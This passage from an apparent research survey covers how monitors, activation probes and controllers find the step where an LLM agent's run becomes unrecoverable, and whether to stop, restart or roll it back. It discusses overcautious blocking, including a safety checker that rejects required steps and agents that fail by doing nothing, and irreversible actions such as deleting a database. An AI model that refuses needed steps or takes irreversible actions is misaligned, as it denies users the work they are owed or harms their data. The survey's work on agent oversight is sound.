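The 66% figure may overstate the share of labels with no drop, for two reasons. First, 43 of the labels came after the certified point of no return, where the agent's chance of success was already near zero and could barely fall. Without them, the share is still at least 54%. Second, many of the comparisons used only 16 continuations on each side, so a real fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would look like no drop about a third of the time. The low number of exact matches is more convincing. The decisive steps are themselves uncertain, so even a perfect judge might match only about 28% of them, but the four models matched less than 4%.

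A bigger issue is that a serious error may barely lower the prefix value if the agent nearly always makes it, because the value before the step already accounts for that likely mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a certain error message 19 times out of 20, and fails whenever it does. Its chance of success is at most 5% before it reads the message and zero after it misreads it. A reader would rightly mark the misreading as the mistake, but the prefix value falls by at most five points.

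The comparison also doesn't test TRAVERSE's own human labels, which belong to other runs. Shen and colleagues had one person label 30 of the failed runs and ten successful ones. They checked ten steps from that person's labels, and the success rate did not drop at five of them. The person marked a mistake in only one successful run, while the two newest models did so in eight. A successful run can contain a real mistake, as TRAVERSE shows, but an overseer who stopped the agent wherever those models marked a mistake would lose most of the successes.

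First-mistake labels better show what an agent should have done differently. They can also cover harm that the tests don't measure, and they don't require running the agent again. Prefix values are better for deciding whether a particular agent should continue, but they don't show what it got wrong. Using both is sensible because the curve of prefix values narrows the search to a few steps, where a reader can look for the faulty assumption.

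### What the location is worth

Shen and colleagues calculated how often the agent would succeed if it abandoned a failing run and started again with its remaining steps. When it restarted at the first step where a fresh start had a success rate at least 0.10 higher than continuing, the expected success rate on the study's tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the certified point of no return raised it to 0.53. Restarting wherever a language model had marked a mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

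The comparison favours the prefix values because it assumes that a controller using them never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, while it counts each false alarm against the language models. Finding the restart point also took hundreds of continuations, and a single successful one would already have solved the task. The result shows how much an accurate predictor that needed little compute would help, but the method is not such a predictor.

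Real restarts supported part of the calculation. The agent succeeded in 39% of 240 fresh runs from 30 restart points. The predicted rate was 45%, and the estimated rate for continuing was 26%. The estimate for continuing may be somewhat too low, because the researchers chose points where continuing had looked poor. For the weaker agent, the calculated gain from restarting was only 0.05, since a fresh start rarely helped it.

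### Runs that cannot be replayed

Replay worked for 70 of the 94 runs that Shen and colleagues tried. The other 24 printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens or lists in a varying order. These agents worked in sealed containers without network access, which makes replay easier. An agent that sends emails, trades on a market or negotiates with a customer changes things that restoring a container cannot undo. A simulator can replace the market or the people involved, but the prefix value then applies only to the simulator.

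Replay also removes the consequences of an irreversible action. After an agent deletes a database, the evaluator can restore the container and try again, but the database's owner can't. For such tasks, the evaluator has to build curves in a test environment before deployment and rely on reading runs and ordinary monitoring afterwards.

### Predicting the loss from internal activations

Sampling hundreds of continuations is impractical for monitoring a live run. A probe of the model's internal activations takes less compute. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes to predict whether an agent would fail at a crafting game or an online shopping task. The probes were at least as informative after the first round of interaction as a monitor of the agent's behaviour was two or three rounds later.

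However, a probe can predict failure without detecting anything about the current run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each task its failure rate reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it uses no information about what happens during a run. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance.

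In their data, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between different tasks or different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and probes of internal activations were also weak. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The same caveat applies to Cho and colleagues' earlier results for automata built from agents' actions, which were measured across many tasks. A predictor of task difficulty can still save computation by avoiding hard tasks, but it can't find the point of no return in a run.

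Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on this narrower problem. They ran continuations from many points in wrong mathematical solutions by two Qwen3 models and defined

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V(h_{t'}),$$

the best prefix value at the current step or any later one in the same solution. This number never rises, so a brief dip doesn't count as a permanent loss. If it is at most 0.1 from the start, the failure is a capability gap. If it stays above 0.1 to the end, the failure is a near miss. In the remaining solutions, it falls to 0.1 or below partway through, and that step is the point at which the model lost the solution.

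A probe trained on final answers gave well-calibrated probabilities overall. Yet with the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of the solutions lost partway through as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of near misses. It missed capability gaps about as often as solutions lost partway through. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, tended to rate solutions lost partway through as less likely to be right than near misses, the reverse of the first probe's order. The order therefore depends on how a probe is trained, and the first probe's misses don't show that the activations lack the information.

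Probes were also poor at finding the point of no return. Subhnil and colleagues compared them with a rule that always picks a late step, based only on the solution's length. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the point of no return did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of several probes beat it in one of two versions. A search using continuations came within two steps of the reference answer 80.4% of the time, but it used the same continuations that had defined the answer, so this result is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

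The reference answers were also rough, since each came from only 4 to 16 continuations at every second step. For about half of the solutions, the researchers had also read the activations for the last step too early. Better probes may therefore exist. For now, a monitor meant to find the fatal step should at least outperform a guess based on length.

### Whether an early error dooms a solution

Errors in mathematical reasoning often come early. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark invalid segments in a small reasoning model's solutions to competition problems. More than 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the text. However, in the solutions that Subhnil and colleagues classed as lost partway, the loss typically came 70–75% of the way through.

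The two figures aren't exactly comparable because the models and problems differed. Part of the gap also comes from the definitions, since a reader marks the first invalid claim, while $V_t^*$ stays high as long as any later point still offers a reasonable chance of success. But the results are consistent with a model that makes an early error, keeps some chance of correcting it, and loses that chance much later.

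Zhu and colleagues also tested recoverability by generating new continuations from the last valid segment before an error. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the right answer. Because these continuations started before the error, they show that the model could have avoided it but don't test whether the model can recover afterwards. In most of the other cases, the model failed even from a valid start, so the marked error may not have caused the failure.

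In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a small model continue wrong solutions from partway through. They chose 2,147 problems that the model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts, took one wrong solution to each and cut it off at different lengths. The model's success rate tended to fall towards zero as the retained part grew longer, though not always steadily. They usually found an intermediate cut-off point from which the model still succeeded about half the time.

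Retrying from late in a wrong solution helps less than retrying from an earlier point. In the examples shown in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a model that rewrote the last quarter of a wrong solution continued with the same mistaken reasoning. This is consistent with the sharp drops in success rate that *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* found in failed solutions.

Success is more lasting, but it isn't completely absorbing either. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a small model continued four times from each of 379 points where it already had the right answer. It kept that answer all four times from 348 of the points and lost it at least twice from 13.

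Training can also improve recovery. Kim and colleagues trained their model to continue from the wrong beginnings they had collected. Its success rate then fell more slowly as they gave it longer stretches of faulty reasoning, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. But the model also became slightly more likely to abandon a correct beginning.

*BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers placed models at dead ends in mazes, where they could reach the goal only by turning back. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back from 0.7% to 15.4%. After training, the probability was still zero at 1,824 of about 2,500 such positions, which makes them policy-specific traps. Training also helped four models recover after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step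 into a mathematical solution, with gains of 4 to 29 percentage points.

A point of no return is therefore specific to one version of an agent. After further training, the same error may do much less harm, so an evaluator has to measure the curve again before using it to decide when to intervene.

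## Acting on a warning

Once a monitor predicts failure, the useful responses depend on whether the agent has already entered a dead end. Before that point, a controller can block the risky action or make it less likely (as the security rule of Fatemi and colleagues does), switch to a recovery policy, or ask a person. Inside a dead end, the remaining options are to stop and save the resources the rest of the run would use, restart the task, or restore an earlier state if the environment allows it. Because a monitor's output seldom shows whether the agent has entered a dead end, a designer also has to consider how each response would affect a run that was going well.

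### Asking a person

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) introduced PAINT, an early method that lets a robot in training call for help when only a person can reset the scene, such as after an object falls off the table. A classifier estimates whether the robot can still return to its starting conditions, and the robot asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5.

The classifier learns from a person's labels, and PAINT needs few of them because irreversibility is absorbing. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so each run switches from reversible to irreversible at most once, and binary search can find the switch. In a run of 500 states, the person first judges state 250. If the robot could still get back from there, the person judges state 375 next, and if not, state 125. About nine judgments are enough to label the whole run. In a simulated maze with trenches, PAINT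 used about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, while two earlier methods needed a label for every state. For a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, PAINT used 8,748 labels instead of 3 million.

The labels also speed up the critic's learning. PAINT replaces the reward in irreversible states with a constant slightly below the lowest normal reward, $R_{\min} - \epsilon$. Since the robot can't leave, the value of entering such a state is $(R_{\min}-\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, and the critic can learn that value directly instead of by bootstrapping. On two simulated manipulation tasks, the robot requested 80 resets on one and 124 on the other, roughly one for every 25,000 steps.

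With PAINT, the agent asks for help after the damage is done, so the method suits training setups in which someone can put the object back. In later theoretical work, the agent asks before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either consult its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is of a kind that an agent could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the agent's rate of questions can fall to zero while it becomes nearly as safe as the mentor.

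*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen, and the mentor demonstrates an action. Without any resets, the agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor approaches zero, as does the rate at which it asks. With $n$-dimensional states, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which is very slow when $n$ is large. Reducing the bound tenfold takes $10^4$ times as many steps for $n=1$ and $10^{22}$ times as many for $n=10$.

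### Interrupting a run that might succeed

An automatic intervention can rescue a failing run, but it can also ruin a good one. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

where $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervening helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

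One study tested two simple interventions, undoing the last action and adding a warning to the agent's context. In a pilot with 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed ($r$) and derailed about 56% of those that would have succeeded ($d$). For intervening to help overall, the agent's failure rate therefore had to exceed $0.56/0.68$, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervening did help. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

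On a question-answering benchmark where the agents usually succeeded, no intervention helped, and one model's success rate fell from 64% to at best 38.5%. The critic that triggered the interventions had an AUROC of 0.94, but this figure pools steps from only 21 test tasks and may partly reflect the critic's ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

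A failure probability also doesn't measure whether help would work. Suppose two runs each have a 95% chance of failing. One agent is stuck in a loop, and a hint would free it half the time. The other has already closed off nearly every route, and a hint would change nothing. A threshold on the failure probability would flag both or neither. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, instead trained a score on the benefit of intervening, which they measured by replaying runs and trying different responses from the same state. In ALFWorld, this reduced the average loss relative to the best response from 0.51 to 0.09, but the gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

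### When stopping pays

Stopping a doomed run saves the rest of its cost, $S$, which is what a missed failure would waste. Stopping a good run loses an amount $L$. If a share $q$ of runs would fail, and the monitor stops a share $h$ of those and a share $f$ of the good ones, stopping pays when

$$q\,h\,S > (1-q)\,f\,L.$$

For a single run, the rule is to stop if the probability of failure exceeds $L/(L+S)$.

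*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides real error rates for such a calculation. The paper's small monitor reads a coding agent's recent steps and stops the run after repeated signs of failure. Of 500 test runs by Qwen3.6-27B, 333 would have succeeded and 167 would have failed. The table combines the paper's results with invented costs of $4 for a missed failure and $5, $10 or $20 for a false stop.

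| Target share of good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Good runs stopped | Net saving, false stop $5 | False stop $10 | False stop $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 16 | $124 | $44 | -$116 |
| 10% | 76 | 33 | $139 | -$26 | -$356 |
| 15% | 97 | 49 | $143 | -$102 | -$592 |
| 25% | 114 | 80 | $56 | -$344 | -$1,144 |

If each false stop costs $5, the best setting is 15%. At $10, only the strictest setting saves money, and at $20 it is better to let every run finish. The base rate of failure matters just as much. If only 10% of runs would fail, the strictest setting would stop about 15 failing runs and 22 good ones, and would lose money even at $5 per false stop.

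A threshold can also behave differently on new tasks. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a similar monitor and tested it on two coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped 3 of 306 successful runs and 6 of 119 failing ones. With the same threshold on SWE-bench Pro, it stopped 40 of 144 successful runs and 30 of 69 failing ones. One likely reason is that successful runs were longer on SWE-bench Pro, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

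Even so, Liang and colleagues report that the cost per solved task on SWE-bench Pro fell by 24%. Their figures imply that total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%. Stopping was therefore worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about 2.4 times the cost of an average run, and most software repairs are probably worth far more.

Setting the error rate for whole runs is safer than setting it for single checks. In Ruan and colleagues' method, the user chooses what share of successful runs to keep, and the method divides the permitted losses among several early checks. With a target of 90%, this saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check. The agent's own forecast can also serve as a monitor. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping whenever the model predicted that its task was infeasible saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered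 success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Restarting without losing the work

A restart makes false stops less harmful, because the agent gets another chance. Shen and colleagues' restart experiments showed that a well-timed fresh start can help, but restarting also discards whatever the agent had got right. Wang and colleagues therefore save the stopped run's code changes and offer them to the new run as an unverified patch that is not applied at first. The new agent can inspect, apply or ignore the patch, but doesn't see the stopped run's reasoning.

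At the 25% setting, ordinary restarts rescued 23 of the 114 failing runs but lost 22 of the 80 good ones, a net gain of one task in 500. Restarts with the saved changes rescued 33 and lost 7, raising the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. They used 44% more tokens than running each task once, compared with 18% more for ordinary restarts. Some of the extra tokens were used because the monitor lets the old run finish its current edits before stopping it. Without that delay, the share of good runs lost rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

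### Restoring an earlier state

Restoring a saved state can undo a fatal step while keeping the good work before it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together before each decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, then adds the note.

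In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some deliberately broken test files without changing them. A wrong setting overwrote six of these files with valid ones. An agent without rewind created new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the files but lost its repairs, and it failed all 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

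When Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, their set of 82 long engineering tasks, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, it rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. MettleBench suits the method well because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, and because a checker reports the first unmet requirement after each submission. In another test, which started from 50 failed runs, agents that could rewind recovered in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for agents that simply continued.

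Removing parts of the system shows why context and environment must go back together:

| Version | Success rate on MettleBench |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| No rewind at all | 62.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than never rewinding, because the agent then acts on an outdated description of the files. If only the files are restored, the agent may believe that a repair is still in place when the rewind has removed it. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that resetting files with Git leaves the memory of running programs unchanged, so they may keep using information from before the reset. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a complete rollback must also remove notes saved to long-term memory and data cached on the server that runs the model.

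After a rollback, the note about the failed attempt may include claims that are no longer true, such as "I have the blue key." General facts, such as "The blue key opens the cellar," still hold. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps general facts, past milestones and the reason for the failure, and leaves out claims about the agent's current state. A reviewer decides whether to roll back, either at the agent's request or at scheduled checks, and a selector looks for the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure.

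On ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, Yu and colleagues' full method succeeded in 76.8% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 67.9% for an agent without recovery. Reflection alone reached 70.5% and rollback alone 69.4%. Averaged across three benchmarks, the full method beat the strongest alternative by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. More frequent rollback was not an advantage. An earlier method rolled back about three times per ScienceWorld task and succeeded in only 53.5% of tasks, while Yu and colleagues' method rolled back less than once per task.

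### Choosing a checkpoint and containing outside effects

The newest checkpoint can already be past the point of no return, in which case restoring it leaves the agent unable to recover. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) treats recoverability as a property of the whole system, which must distinguish saved states from states that are fit for reuse. For example, if version A of a document passed its checks and the later version B failed them, the system should resume from A after a crash. It must also check that the next action is allowed, and stop if no permitted combination of state and action exists.

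In 24 constructed cases, a rule that always restored the newest version restored the rejected version every time. The agent later repaired the document in all 24 cases, so checking only the final result would have missed the error. The experiment shows a hidden risk, but it does not show that the stricter rule solves more tasks.

Even a good checkpoint may not let an agent continue if it is unclear whether an earlier action affected an outside system. If a payment request times out, for example, the payment may still have gone through, and a retry could charge the customer twice. AgentRewind restores only the files in its working folder, so it cannot bring back a record deleted from an outside database or recall a sent email. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that few systems can reverse such effects or even trace which decisions they would have to repair. One precaution in *Securing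 and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is to hold outside actions in a buffer and check them while the agent can still cancel them.

### When caution blocks the goal

A monitor that blocks every risky step may make the goal unreachable. Suppose every route to the goal includes one step with a 10% chance of leading to a dead end and is otherwise safe. With a per-step risk limit of 5%, the agent avoids dead ends but never reaches the goal, whereas with no limit it would succeed 90% of the time. Raising the limit to 10% allows the necessary step, but it also allows unnecessary steps that are just as risky, and their risks add up over a run.

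The agent can avoid this problem by comparing actions by the highest chance of success still achievable after each one. The necessary step leaves a 90% chance of success, which is the best available, so the agent may take it. An unnecessary 10% risk beforehand would lower that chance to 81%, so the agent should refuse it.

Irreversibility is an especially crude reason to refuse an action, because some tasks require irreversible steps. PAINT assumes that the best route never leaves the region from which the agent can return to its start. This assumption fails in Spanner, which has a one-way corridor, and in many Sokoban levels. In the maze, PAINT's classifier marked nearly everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including safe areas. This narrowed the search without doing harm, but the same classifier would obstruct an agent whose goal was in one of those safe areas.

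Checking every action can have a similar drawback for language-model agents. Zhuang and colleagues tested a separate model that rejected actions it classified as unsafe. On MettleBench, a GPT-5.4 agent with this check did markedly worse than one without it, possibly because the checking model blocked steps that the tasks required.

An evaluation that counts only accidents will miss an agent that fails by doing nothing, since that agent has no accidents. Zhang and Liu therefore include cases in which the system must continue as well as cases in which it must stop. In their main test, 24 of the 36 runs required stopping, so a system that always stopped would have scored 67% without completing any work.
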